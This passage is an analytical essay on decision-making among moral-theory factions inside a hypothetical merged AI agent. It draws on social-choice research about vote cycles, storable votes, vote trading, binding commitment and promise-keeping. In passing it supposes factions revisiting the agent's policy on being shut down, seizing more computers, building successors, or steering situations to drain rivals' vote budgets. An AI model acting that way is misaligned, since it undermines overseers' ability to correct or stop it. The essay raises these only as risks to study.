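Suppose two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. If the agent starts with A and someone proposes C, C wins. B then beats C, and A beats B, so three votes bring the agent back to A. If the parliament instead votes on two of the options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so a faction that controls the agenda can get its favourite by scheduling it last.

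The agent can also end up worse off than when it started. Suppose every theory ranks a slightly damaged version of A just below A itself. Starting from A, the parliament votes for C, then for B, and then for the damaged A, which beats B by two to one. Every delegate would rather have kept the original A. If the delegates for theories 2 and 3 had foreseen this, they would have voted against the first change.

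Putting all the options into one decision prevents that loss, but it doesn't make the result stable. If failing to agree would leave each theory as badly off as its worst option, the Nash solution is a lottery that gives A, B and C a one-third chance each. If the lottery picks A, two thirds of the delegates still prefer C, and they would win a new vote if the rules allowed one.

Proportional chances voting with a real lottery creates a different reason to vote again. A faction with a third of the votes has a one in three chance of winning a two-way contest. If it can call the same vote again after each loss without penalty, its chance of winning at least once in five attempts is about 87%. Its opponents could then call new votes to reverse the result. Newberry and Ord leave open when a parliament should repeal its earlier policies, and a merged agent would need to settle this before its first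 vote.

### Carrying influence forward

Factions could also take decisions in turn but carry some influence from one to the next, most simply by making promises. Suppose Jenny's choice about the lives comes first, and the utilitarians give way in return for a promise about the money. By the second choice, the common-sense delegates already have what they wanted most. Keeping the promise leaves them with 9, while breaking it and tossing a coin gives them 9.5 on average and lowers the utilitarians from 9 to −0.5. Unless something makes the promise binding, the utilitarians should refuse to give way.

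*Storable Votes* (Casella, 2002) proposes a scheme in which saved votes can take the place of the promise. The published version (Casella, 2005) describes a committee that meets regularly and decides by majority. Members can save votes from one meeting and use them at a later one where they care more about the result.

Casella (2011), in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, studies a simpler version for a series of proposals that the members know in advance. Each member has one vote on each proposal and a single bonus vote to use on any of them. This would solve Jenny's problem. If each theory has one delegate, the utilitarian puts the bonus vote on the money and wins by two votes to one, and the common-sense delegate wins on the lives in the same way. They reach (9, 9) without bargaining or promises, and neither can take back a bonus vote after casting it.

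Storable votes aren't fully efficient in general, but Casella finds that they typically make members better off on average. The analysis suggests that this holds if there are enough voters, their preferences are not too polarised, or the series of decisions is long enough. A merged agent might have only two or three factions with sharply opposed goals, so it would have to rely on a long series of decisions, which a long-lived AI could plausibly face. Voters don't seem to need to calculate perfectly either. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006), participants didn't follow the theoretically best strategies, which are hard to work out, but they cast more votes when they cared more, and the efficiency they achieved was very close to what the theory predicted.

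Smaller factions get less protection. Suppose the utilitarians have 60 votes on each of Jenny's two choices and 60 bonus votes, while the common-sense delegates have 40 and 40. The utilitarians can put 30 bonus votes on each choice, for 90 on each. Their opponents can reach 80 at most, so they lose both, and the result is (10, −10). With ten choices and the same number of bonus votes, the majority could guarantee a win on only two, and the minority could win one of the others by putting all its bonus votes on it. *Minorities and storable votes* (2005) similarly concludes that the majority can usually outvote the minority, which wins only when it cares a great deal and the majority cares little, so total efficiency falls little or even rises.

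That protection depends on the majority not knowing where the minority will concentrate its votes. Factions in a merged agent might be able to read one another's plans, and the majority could then save its bonus votes for the decision the minority had chosen.

### Vote budgets in simulated agents

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* offers some evidence for this from simple AI agents. In its method, Nash voting, each theory has a voter with a fixed budget for a whole series of actions. At every step, the voters can spend any amount for or against each available action. The program weights each vote by the credence in that voter's theory, carries out the action with the highest total and deducts what each voter spent. Each voter learns by trial and error how to get the best results by its own theory's standards.

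The researchers tested the method on versions of the trolley problem, in which the agent can divert a runaway trolley from a group of people towards one bystander. With only one trolley, both voters used all their votes, since they had no later decision to save them for. The theory with the higher credence won, however many people were in danger. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row and didn't know how many people the second would threaten, the voters learned to save votes if the first threatened only a few. The result of the first decision then depended partly on the stakes.

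Another version included a compromise. The agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. The utilitarian voter valued these options at −1, −2 and minus the size of the group, and the deontological voter valued them at −4, −1 and 0. When the group is large, diverting the trolley is nearly the best option for both. The agent never chose it, apart from a few stray results, because the voter with more credence could always force through its favourite. When the researchers trained the voters without telling them which theory the other voter held, the agent sometimes did choose the compromise. This supports the worry that factions would compromise less if they knew one another's goals too well.

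Training often failed to reach a stable equilibrium. The agents were tiny compared with today's models, so that result may not carry over. The researchers also raised a problem they didn't test: a faction might steer the agent into situations where its rivals had a lot at stake, to make them use up their budgets. This would probably get worse with more capable factions.

The researchers' alternative, variance voting, has no budget. It puts the theories on a common scale by measuring how much each one's scores vary, on average, across the situations the agent meets, and adds up the scores weighted by credence. This is close to MEC with scales that stay fixed from one decision to the next. It selected the compromise when the credences were fairly similar, and it accounted for the stakes even in a single decision. But adding a "doomsday" option that neither theory would recommend changed many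 of the results. It increased the spread of the utilitarian scores more than that of the deontological ones, which weakened the utilitarian vote on everything else. As with the rat study in Abdullah's case, a faction might exploit this by proposing terrible options.

### Reopening a closed decision

With storable votes or vote budgets, factions don't need to promise anything about the next decision, but these methods work only if past decisions can't be reopened. Suppose two factions have two storable votes each and two decisions to make. The first faction spends both votes on the decision it cares about most and wins. The second faction wins the other decision with one vote, then reopens the first and reverses it with its last vote, because its opponent has none left. If both factions expected this, they would save votes to defend what they had already won, and lose much of the benefit of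 concentrating them. A faction might even reopen a decision it didn't care about to make a rival spend votes defending it.

Trading lottery tickets, as in the marketplace model, has a similar weakness. Jenny's utilitarian representative could swap its ticket for the choice about the lives for the other side's ticket for the choice about the money. Each would then control the choice it cares about most, which fits Lloyd's claim that property rights give theories more influence over choices where more is at stake for them. Once both sides have handed over their tickets, neither needs to promise anything more. But they can't trade tickets for a decision that nobody has foreseen, and if reopening a decision meant issuing new tickets, the side that had traded its ticket away would want to reopen it.

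Some decisions can't be reopened because the agent can't undo them. Jenny can't bring anyone back to life, and she can't recover money that a charity has already spent. But the factions in a merged agent could at any time revisit its policy on whether people may shut it down. The founders could forbid a second vote on such decisions or make one difficult to hold, but either rule would also make mistakes harder to correct.

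Fixed weights deal with repeated votes more easily. If a faction raises a question again and the facts haven't changed, the weighted sum gives the same answer, so the faction gains nothing by asking. To get a different answer, it would have to change the weights, and it would have reason to try whenever the decisions that came up suited the other factions better than the founders had expected.

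## Does vote trading between factions come to an end?

When two factions trade votes, they change what the agent will do, which can give other factions a reason to trade. It isn't obvious that this would ever stop. Consider three factions, A, B and C, with one vote each on two proposals, X and Y. A majority decides each proposal. The factions value the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | A | B | C |
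|---|---|---|---|
| Neither passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X only | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Y only | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Both pass | 2 | 2 | −4 |

Only A supports X and only B supports Y, so without trading, both proposals fail. But A can give B its vote on Y in return for B's vote on X. A then casts two votes for X, B casts two for Y, and both proposals pass by two to one. A and B get 2 each, and C gets −4.

After this swap, no group of factions can gain by trading again. No other outcome is better for both A and B. A and C would both prefer that only X pass, but they can't defeat Y because B holds two of the three votes on it. Similarly, B and C can't defeat X because A holds two of the votes on it.

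Trading stops even though the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. A and B prefer passing both proposals to passing neither, A and C prefer passing only X to passing both, and B and C prefer passing neither to passing only X. The cycle has no effect after the swap because two of the three factions no longer always hold a majority of the votes. A and C hold only one of the three votes on Y, so they cannot block it.

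Suppose instead that A and B keep their own votes and only promise to support each other's proposals. If B keeps its promise and A votes against Y, X passes and Y fails. A gets 3 instead of 2, and B gets −1. B is equally tempted to vote against X, and if both break their promises, neither proposal passes. If only A breaks its promise and the rules allow another vote, B and C can repeal X, which returns the factions to where they started. In this example, trading therefore ends only if a faction that gives up a vote loses control of it.

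### Why the trades can run out

Casella and Palfrey (2019), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, study vote trading with any number of voters and yes-or-no proposals. A group may exchange votes if doing so gives all its members an outcome they prefer, and trading continues until no such group is left. The voters are short-sighted and judge each trade as if the vote came immediately afterwards. Casella and Palfrey prove that some sequence of trades always leads to a stable allocation of votes, which no group could gain by changing. This remains true if the rules limit who can trade with whom.

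The proof, which Casella and Palfrey (2018) set out in an earlier version of the paper, gives each voter a score. The score is the voter's number of votes on each proposal times how much the voter cares about that proposal, for or against, added up across all proposals. A starts with 3 + 1 = 4. After the swap, A has two votes on X and none on Y, so its score is 6. Even if A held every vote, its score would be only 12, so it can't go on forever making trades that raise its score.

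However, some trades lower the traders' scores, and a sequence that includes them can return to its starting point. Suppose four of seven factions each have a project worth 2 to that faction and −1 to each of the other three, while the last three factions like all four projects. Every project passes by four votes to three, and each of the first four factions gets −1. These four can arrange swaps that defeat all the projects, which raises their scores to 0. Two of them then swap back and revive their own projects, which gives them 1 each and leaves the other two with −2. The other two also swap back, and all four return to −1.

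Casella and Palfrey show that trading leaves this loop and reaches a stable allocation with probability one if every trade that benefits all its participants has some probability of happening next. This is because there are only finitely many ways to distribute the votes, and from each of them some sequence of trades leads to a stable allocation. Suppose that sequence never takes more than ten trades and always has at least a 1% chance of happening. The chance that trading is still unsettled after 500 blocks of ten trades is then at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. With many factions and proposals, though, the sequence's probability could be far below 1%, and the theorem sets no useful limit on how long trading might take.

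If any group can trade, including all the factions together, a stable allocation also produces a Pareto-optimal outcome, because otherwise the factions could all gain from one more trade. But this doesn't protect C, since passing both proposals is Pareto optimal even though C gets −4. An allocation is also stable if one faction holds a majority of the votes on every proposal, since that faction already gets everything it wants.

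### The paradox of vote trading

Earlier writers were more pessimistic. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, thought that occasional trading was probably good for a group, but that systematic trading could make everyone worse off. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, work through their example, which has three voters and six proposals:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
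|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| **Q** | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **R** | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

Without trading, every proposal passes by two to one and each voter gets a total of 2. But Q and R can swap votes so that proposals 1 and 2 both fail. Each gives up a proposal worth 2 and blocks one worth −4, so each gains 2. P liked both proposals and loses 6. P and Q then do the same with proposals 3 and 4, which R liked, and P and R do it with 5 and 6, which Q liked. By the end, each voter has gained 2 twice and lost 6 once, so they all have 0 instead of 2.

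If only pairs can trade, trading stops there. If all three can trade together, they can return the votes and get 2 each again, but Q and R then have the same reason to swap as before. Casella and Macé point out that trading could also end if Q and R followed their first swap with a second one that defeats proposals 3 and 6. Only 4 and 5 would then pass, giving Q and R 5 each and P −8. Because Q and R would have formed an alliance against P, no further trade would benefit everyone involved, and trading would end.

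Trading can also do harm without making everyone worse off. In *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, Jones (2024) models voters who don't know one another's preferences and consider a single swap with an anonymous partner. Jones finds that such trades usually lower the group's total utility because they override the majority. In the case of A, B and C, the swap leaves the total at zero.

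Riker and Brams also doubted that trading would reach a stable outcome. They cited R. E. Park, who had shown that there is generally no such outcome when a majority can use trades to make all its members better off than without trading. A and B are such a majority. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, went further, claiming that the preferences needed for vote trading are the same as those that produce a majority cycle.

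Casella and Macé explain much of the disagreement. Park's argument depends on when voters can undo a deal and whether anyone enforces it, but he specified neither. If voters can undo deals, the cycle can break up A and B's agreement. If trades are binding, a majority cycle and an endless series of trades are separate problems. Casella and Palfrey give an example with five voters and three proposals in which the outcome without trading would beat every other in a majority vote, yet trading leads the voters away from it.

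### Factions that look ahead

In that example, the second voter makes the first trade and goes from −2 to 4. Two more trades by other voters then bring this voter down to −7. A voter who had foreseen this would have refused the first trade, so we might expect foresight to improve trading.

Casella and Palfrey find that it can instead put a stable allocation out of reach. In their model of foresight, voters join a trade only if they prefer the outcome at the end of the whole sequence to the current one. Consider five voters with these values:

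| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Y** | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

Without trading, X fails and Y passes. Voters 1 and 3 would both gain from a swap that reverses these results, so the starting allocation is not stable. But if they make that swap, voters 2 and 4 will gain from a second swap that reverses the results again. The allocation after the second swap is stable, and short-sighted voters would reach it. Far-sighted voters can't, because voters 1 and 3 have no reason to start a sequence of swaps that ends with the outcome they already have.

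Voters 1 and 3 would probably do nothing. In an appendix, Casella and Palfrey consider a weaker definition of stability, under which the factions can keep their current allocation if no allocation that beats it would last. Some allocation is always stable in this sense, so the negative result depends partly on the definition. Foresight also makes no difference to A, B and C. A and B still gain from their swap, and C can't persuade either of them to undo it. "Y only" is A's worst outcome and "X only" is B's, so neither would give up the votes that prevent it.

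Casella and Macé report a laboratory experiment in which more than two thirds of the final vote allocations were stable in the short-sighted sense. The results clearly contradicted the far-sighted model. But participants often collected extra votes on proposals they cared about even when those votes changed nothing, perhaps to protect themselves against later trades. The factions of a capable AI could probably look much further ahead than these participants, so the experiment may be weak evidence about how they would trade.

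### What a new proposal does

These theorems are about committees, so applying them to a merged agent is an inference. They assume a fixed list of proposals, which a merged agent is unlikely to have.

Suppose A and B have made their swap, but the agent hasn't yet acted on X or Y. A new proposal, Z, is worth −2 to A, 5 to B and −1 to C, and each faction gets one vote on it. Z would fail two to one. But B can give C one of its two votes on Y in return for C's vote on Z. Y now fails and Z passes. B loses 3 on Y and gains 5 on Z, so its total rises from 2 to 4. C avoids a loss of 2 on Y and accepts a loss of 1 on Z, so its total rises from −4 to −3. A had no part in the trade, and its total drops from 2 to 1.

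The factions have reversed one of the two results of the original deal without breaking any agreement. The new allocation is also stable, because A holds two votes on X and B holds two on Z, but it might last only until the next proposal. Casella and Palfrey's argument works because each faction's score has a maximum, and every new proposal that a faction cares about raises that maximum. Adding Z, for example, raises B's maximum from 12 to 27. If new proposals keep arriving, the factions may never run out of trades.

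C also has a reason to look for proposals like Z. A faction that lost out in earlier trades can get back into the bargaining by proposing something one of the winners wants badly enough to trade for.

Whoever writes the list could do even more damage. Casella and Macé describe a result by Câmara and Eguia in which each of three voters has an issue that is worth 3 to that voter and −2 to each of the others. Each issue would fail on its own, and so would a single bill containing all three, because every voter would lose 1. But an agenda setter can split each issue in half and write three bills, each combining halves of two different issues. Each bill gives the two voters whose issues it includes 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so it passes, though the third voter loses 2. After all three bills pass, every voter has lost 1 overall. A merged agent whose factions could split and combine proposals freely would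 need some protection against this.

### Interacting decisions, vetoes and promises

Casella and Palfrey also assume that the decisions are separable, as Jenny's two choices were. But the factions of a merged agent would share computers and money, so many of their decisions would interact. If X and Y need the same computers, X might be worth only 0.5 to A when Y also passes. The swap would give A 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and A would refuse it. A faction might not know how much a vote on X was worth, or even which way to cast it, until it knew what would happen to Y. Such a faction would have no well-defined score, and the proof would no longer work.

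The founders might not choose majority rule either. If every faction had a veto, C could block both X and Y, and A and B would gain nothing by swapping votes. Casella and Palfrey expect their framework to extend to vetoes and to rules that require more than a simple majority, but different trades would benefit a group, so the stable allocations would also be different.

The most important assumption is probably that trades are binding. In the model, a vote is like a paper ballot that its new owner can use or trade again. A merged agent would need to protect its record of who holds each vote in the same way as its ownership records.

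Binding promises could replace transferred votes. *Democratic Policy Decisions with Decentralized Promises Contingent on Vote Outcome* (Lazrak and Zhang, 2023) studies a committee whose members can promise one another payments that depend on whether a reform passes. If the reform's total gains exceed its total losses, there is always a set of promises that gets it passed and that no group would gain by overturning. Suppose the factions vote on Z alone and can pay one another in a currency that each values equally. A and C would lose 3 between them if Z passed, and together they can defeat it, so B has to promise them at least 3 in total. If B offered only 2, all of it to C, A could offer C 1.5 to vote against Z, and both A and C would do better. B gains 5 from Z, so it would still benefit after paying 3.

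Moral theories have no obvious currency. The factions of a merged agent might be able to compensate one another with computing time, but they might not all value it equally. Lazrak and Zhang also assume that someone enforces the promises.

Factions that expect to deal with one another indefinitely might not need enforcement. If the votes on X and Y kept recurring, and a broken promise ended all future cooperation, A would keep its promise as long as it cared about each round at least a third as much as the one before. A chapter of *Strategic Behaviour in Political Bargaining* (Godo Luque, 2025), written with Vincent Anesi, proves a much more general result for legislators who have private preferences that change over time, can't make binding commitments or pay one another, and can replace the current policy in every period.

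No single policy is likely to last in these conditions, so Godo Luque and Anesi ask whether a rule for choosing policies could last. Such a rule stays fixed while the policies it selects change with the legislators' preferences. They prove that patient legislators can follow any rule in a large class very closely almost all the time, provided that policies can vary in enough different ways. In general, this class includes the rule that maximises the legislators' total utility. Small adjustments to later policies reward legislators for being honest and punish them for departing from the rule.

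This is encouraging for a long-lived agent that makes complicated decisions. But the theorem shows only that such arrangements are possible. Infinitely many other rules could last too, including ones that ignore everyone's preferences and always choose the same policy. The arrangements also require the legislature to continue with the same members and voting rule. A vote to build a successor without C could end the relationship that kept A and B honest.

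### Trading when every vote counts

Under majority rule, a vote is worth something only if it might change the result, whereas under proportional chances voting with a real lottery, every vote changes an option's chance of winning. Without trading, X and Y would each have a one-third chance of passing, so A and B would expect 2/3 each and C would expect −4/3. The swap raises both chances to two thirds, so A and B expect 4/3 each and C expects −8/3. Here too, trading stops after one swap. A would like C's vote on X but has nothing to offer in return, because it has already given away its vote on Y. B is in the same position with C's vote on Y.

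The lottery makes the trading in Riker and Brams's example last longer. Every proposal starts with a two-thirds chance of passing, so each voter expects 4/3. The three swaps reduce the chances to one third and each voter's expectation to 2/3. The pairs would stop there under majority rule, because their remaining votes couldn't change anything. Under the lottery, P and Q both still gain if P gives Q its vote on proposal 2 in return for Q's vote on proposal 5. The other pairs can make similar swaps. After six swaps in total, every proposal is certain to fail and all three voters get 0.

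A version of Casella and Palfrey's argument shows that swaps between pairs must eventually end under the lottery, as long as the two factions exchange only votes on proposals they disagree about. Each faction's expected gain from a swap is then the rise in its score divided by the number of votes on each proposal. Every swap therefore raises two scores and leaves the others unchanged, which can't go on forever. Larger groups can still trade in an endless loop, as the seven factions do, because each step still benefits the factions that take it under the lottery.

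A participant in the 2014 forum discussion of the parliamentary model expected delegates to trade away their votes on everything except the issue they cared about most. The result on each issue would then depend on how many delegates ranked it first. Riker and Brams's voters come close to this, since each ends up with all the votes on the two proposals he most wants to defeat. The same participant thought delegates would exaggerate their preferences to get better terms, as the founders of a merged AI might.

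Another participant worried that delegates might give up influence on contested issues to gain more on issues that were already nearly settled. This could make sense under the lottery, because raising a chance of winning from 98% to 99% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. A proposal with 80 of 100 votes can lose a few supporters without any effect under majority rule, but under the lottery each vote that changes sides makes it less likely to pass. Until the agent holds the draw, any new proposal could therefore give a faction a reason to trade away its votes for the earlier one.

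## Can the factions bind themselves in advance?

Factions may keep trading for as long as new proposals arrive, and they may break promises when it suits them. They could try to avoid both problems by agreeing at the founding on a binding plan that covers every decision and every piece of news. But Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2016), in *Collective Commitment*, show that in many cases the members of a group who can't settle a matter later can't agree on a plan for it in advance either.

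### A reform that might grow

Their first example is a legislature with three equal groups, A, B and C, that decides by majority. It can keep the status quo, which is worth 0 to everyone, or adopt a moderate reform, which is worth 1 to A, 2 to B and −2 to C. Adopting the reform may reveal that a radical expansion is feasible, and the groups then vote on whether to expand. The radical version is worth −2 to A, 3 to B and 1 to C. If the chance that expansion proves feasible is one half, the three possible plans have these average values:

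| Plan | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate reform only | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Reform, with expansion if feasible | −½ | 2½ | −½ |

Suppose first that the groups can't commit to anything. If expansion proves feasible, B and C will vote for it. A foresees this and opposes the reform from the start, although it would like the moderate version. C opposes it too, because there is a 50% chance that expansion won't be feasible and C will be left with the moderate reform. The status quo wins two to one.

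Now suppose the groups can bind themselves. A proposes to B that they commit the legislature to the moderate reform and rule out any expansion. Both prefer this to the status quo. C then offers B a different commitment, to expand if possible, which raises B from 2 to 2½ and C from −2 to −½. But A can remind C that having no reform would be better for both of them than C's plan. The three plans form a Condorcet cycle, and the groups are back at the status quo even though commitment was free and fully reliable.

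Roessler and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in any finite series of yes-or-no decisions under majority rule, if the voters look ahead and are never indifferent. If some plan beats the one they would reach without commitment, the two plans belong to a Condorcet cycle, so the voters can't agree on what to commit to. If one plan beats all the others, it leads to the same results as voting without commitment, so the voters don't need to commit.

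The proof takes a rival plan and corrects it one decision at a time, starting with the last. Wherever the plan calls for something that a majority would reject when the time came, the proof substitutes the majority's choice. The corrected plan differs from the old one only at that point, so the same majority prefers it. The proof then corrects the earlier decisions in the same way, working back to the first. Each version beats the previous one, and the final version is the plan that the voters would reach without commitment. If the original rival also beats that plan, the majority preferences form a cycle.

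In the example, the rival is "moderate reform only". B and C would expand when they could, so the first correction allows expansion. A and C would then reject the reform at the outset, so the second correction drops it. The result is no reform, which A and B like less than the plan they started with.

The plans that complete the cycle are sometimes rather contrived. In a case that Roessler and colleagues adapt from the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, a reform helps one of three groups and harms the other two, and nobody knows beforehand which group will gain. Suppose each group loses 5 when the reform starts, and in each period the winner gains 11 and each loser loses 1. Over two periods the winner nets 17 and each loser nets −7, an average of 1 per group. But the two losing groups would vote to stop after one period, and a one-period reform is worth −2 per group on average.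 So nobody votes to start it, though every group would expect to gain from a commitment to keep it for two periods.

That commitment loses to a more selective one. Groups 2 and 3 would prefer to stop the reform early if group 1 turns out to win. Groups 1 and 3 would then prefer to also stop it early if group 2 wins. The reform would then continue only if group 3 wins, and groups 1 and 2 would prefer no reform at all to that.

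Roessler and colleagues suggest avoiding the cycle by considering only plans that treat similar groups alike. The two-period reform then beats every alternative. The founders of a merged agent could likewise refuse to discuss plans that single out one faction. But every step in the cycle benefits a majority, so the founders would need a reason to accept this restriction. Roessler and colleagues acknowledge that imposing it is already a form of commitment.

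### Who decides at the founding, and who decides later?

Besides majority rule, the theorem covers vetoes, supermajorities and voting weights that change over time, as long as a condition called power consistency holds. Power consistency requires that, when two plans differ only in what to do about one matter, any coalition able to settle that matter when it comes up can also choose between the two plans at the founding. Roessler and colleagues prove that if the condition fails, there are preferences for which commitment leads to a plan that beats every other, including the one the voters would have reached without commitment.

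They illustrate the condition with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A prude would like nobody to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but would rather read it herself than let a lewd acquaintance enjoy it. The acquaintance would like to read it, but would prefer that the prude had to. If each decides alone, he reads it, although both would prefer that she did. They could agree that she will read it and he won't. Power consistency would keep her right to refuse in force when they choose the plan, so "nobody reads it" would replace the agreement. He would then use his right to read it, which completes a cycle. The agreement can work only if both give up rights that they will later want to use. Wentworth and Lorell's pizza contract worked the same way, by removing vetoes that each faction would have used.

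Roessler and colleagues write about legislatures and other human groups, so the following claims about a merged agent are inferences. Founding the agent would normally require unanimity, since any founder could refuse to join. If its factions later decide by majority, power consistency fails, and a binding plan might be very valuable.

In a variation on the reform example, once the reform is under way, the groups can also choose a settlement worth ½ to each of them whether or not expansion is feasible. All three prefer this to the status quo, but a majority will always abandon it, because A and B prefer the moderate reform if expansion is impossible, and B and C prefer the radical one if it is feasible. Without commitment, A and C therefore still reject the reform, and everyone gets 0. Committing by majority doesn't help, because A and B would replace the settlement with the moderate reform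 and the cycle would start again. But if a commitment needs the agreement of all three groups, they can commit to the settlement. It is the only plan they all prefer to the status quo, and replacing it with any other would make at least one group worse off.

If the same factions decide by the same rule throughout, a commitment stage may only move their dispute to the point when they choose their commitments. Factions that already decide by majority vote might face this problem if they also decided by majority vote to write a constitution.

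The factions could instead bind themselves indirectly, by making later votes harder to win. Suppose five factions will vote on two projects. A, B and E like the first project, and C, D and E like the second. Each project is worth 1 to a faction that likes it and −3 to one that doesn't. Under simple majority rule, both projects pass, which leaves E with 2 and the other four with −2 each. If the factions first vote on the rule, those four will choose a two-thirds majority, so that neither project passes and everyone gets 0.

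This leaves four of the five factions better off, and nobody has to promise anything about particular projects. The theorem still applies, though. A, B and E would rather commit to the first project alone than to neither. C, D and E would rather add the second project, and the four that dislike the combination would then prefer neither project. Roessler and colleagues use a similar case to show that choosing a voting rule is one more decision in the series.

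A faction might also gain power after the founding, by taking control of more of the agent's computers or becoming better at persuading the rest. Roessler and colleagues note that commitment can protect later decisions from a small group that has become too strong. Commitment would be most useful to a merged agent in such cases, but also hardest to enforce.

### Factions with different degrees of patience

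Factions might want to break a plan even if power never shifts and nothing unexpected happens. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) study groups whose members differ in how much they care about the future. In their example, Constantine and Patience share everything they consume and choose the option with the higher sum of their utilities. Each day of delay multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.5 for Constantine and by 0.8 for Patience.

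If they can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 7.5 + 12 = 19.5 and take the 10. If they can have 10 tomorrow or 15 the day after, they compare 5 + 8 = 13 with 3.75 + 9.6 = 13.35 and plan to wait. But tomorrow they will face the first choice again, and if they still add their utilities with equal weight, they will take the 10. They reverse the plan even though Constantine wanted the 10 all along and Patience always wanted the 15.

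In *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv prove that if a group's members discount the future at different rates, any well-behaved collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences must either follow a single member's discount rate or be inconsistent over time. Equal weights therefore don't cause the inconsistency. Jackson and Yariv draw the same conclusion about a single decision-maker who contains several "personalities", which is close to the case of a merged agent.

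Voting doesn't remove the problem. Suppose one faction cares only about today, another halves the value of a benefit with each period of delay, and a third counts all periods equally. They choose between three plans, which are worth the following amounts to them:

| Benefits in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Only today | Half value each period | All periods equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
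| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The second plan beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each by two votes to one. These factions all like the same things, so founders could end up in a cycle just because some are more patient than others.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, answer the claim about inconsistency by pointing out that Jackson and Yariv assume the group ranks future benefits in the same way whatever the date. If the group may change its members' weights over time, it can carry out its plans without obeying a dictator. To do so, it must multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every day. Constantine and Patience start with equal weights. A day later their weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.8, or about 38% to 62%, so they wait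 for the 15 as planned.

If the founders fix a compromise utility function on the first day, however, Constantine's weight falls below 1% after ten days. He accepts this because at first he hardly cares about what happens ten days later. When the tenth day arrives, he cares about it as much as he once cared about the first, and he would like equal weights again. The plan is consistent for the group as a whole, but the impatient faction has a growing reason to reopen it.

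Millner and Heal argue that resetting the weights later would often be unfair. They imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later a planner ignores this history and divides what remains equally, so Ada gets some of Bertha's savings. They think most people would say that Ada should live with her choices. There is also a practical objection, because Bertha would have had good reason to spend her share sooner if she had expected the second division. The patient factions of a merged agent might likewise rush to use up resources if they expected the others to reset the weights.

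Millner and Heal find it more plausible that a group will start afresh at each date if its members are replaced over time, as when successive generations decide how much oil to extract. A merged agent could fall between a group whose members stay and one whose members are replaced. Its factions might last, but they might also be rewritten so often that the later ones don't feel responsible for what the earlier ones used.

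### What would hold a later majority to the plan?

A merged agent may have no outside court to enforce its founding plan, particularly if it is more powerful than anyone who might try to enforce it. Its factions would then need something inside the agent that a later majority couldn't override.

The factions could hand the terms to a part of the agent that can't bargain. In *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AIs might make credible commitments by deploying subagents that have to follow instructions others can inspect. The founders of a merged agent might give such a subagent control of the voting records, or of the computers needed to build a successor. But the subagent would have to resist an agent that was becoming more capable, perhaps for a very long time, while its own instructions stayed the same. The Center also warns that commitments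 can make conflict worse if the parties lock in incompatible demands. For example, two founders couldn't merge if each had already built a successor that could accept no less than 60% of the resources.

If the factions can't bind themselves in advance, they have to rely on one another's promises. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo worries that later versions of an agent will face great pressure to break earlier versions' promises, especially if the earlier versions were badly mistaken and the promises have become burdensome. Some decision theorists would reply that an agent should keep a promise if others relied on a correct prediction that it would. Ngo doubts this works here, because the earlier versions would typically not be intelligent enough to predict what the later ones would do.

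Ngo tentatively answers by appealing to symmetry. An agent that breaks its past self's promises has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Since every version benefits if its successors keep its promises, many agents might settle on keeping promises as an obvious common policy. Ngo names finding out whether such a policy exists as a goal for further research.

### Does self-trust work?

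The argument gives each version a reason to keep promises if it expects its successors to copy its behaviour. But if every version expects its successors to break promises whatever it does, keeping an old promise means giving something up for no benefit, so every version breaks its promises and the expectation comes true. Trust and distrust can both sustain themselves, and symmetry alone doesn't determine which one an agent ends up with.

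*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a post from a research project that Ngo mentored, explores this problem. In one example, Dean would get more work done if he went to bed early, but he stays up working because he doesn't trust tomorrow's Dean to make use of the rest. Tomorrow's Dean does the same. The post also gives a formal model in which each version of an agent correctly predicts its successors and responds as well as it can, yet the agent stays in a poor routine because leaving it would bring permanent punishment. The post then discusses whether later versions would carry out that punishment.

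The same doubt applies to the threats that might protect a good bargain. Suppose a merged agent repeatedly faces the reform problem, and its three factions have promised to choose the settlement worth ½ to each. When expansion is impossible, A can gain ½ by joining B to impose the moderate reform. When expansion is feasible, C can gain ½ by joining B to impose the radical one. B would break the promise every time but can't do so alone. If the factions never adopt a reform again after one betrayal, A or C would gain ½ once by betraying the others and lose ½ in every later round. They will therefore keep their promises if they care about each round at least half as much as the one before.

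Many long-lived agents would be patient enough, but the threat may not be believable. After a betrayal, all three factions would do better to forgive it and return to the settlement than to get 0 forever. If A expects them to forgive it, the threat no longer deters A. To make the threat believable, the factions would have to be willing to hurt themselves to punish a betrayal. A wiser later version of the agent might find this as foolish as the promise it was meant to protect.

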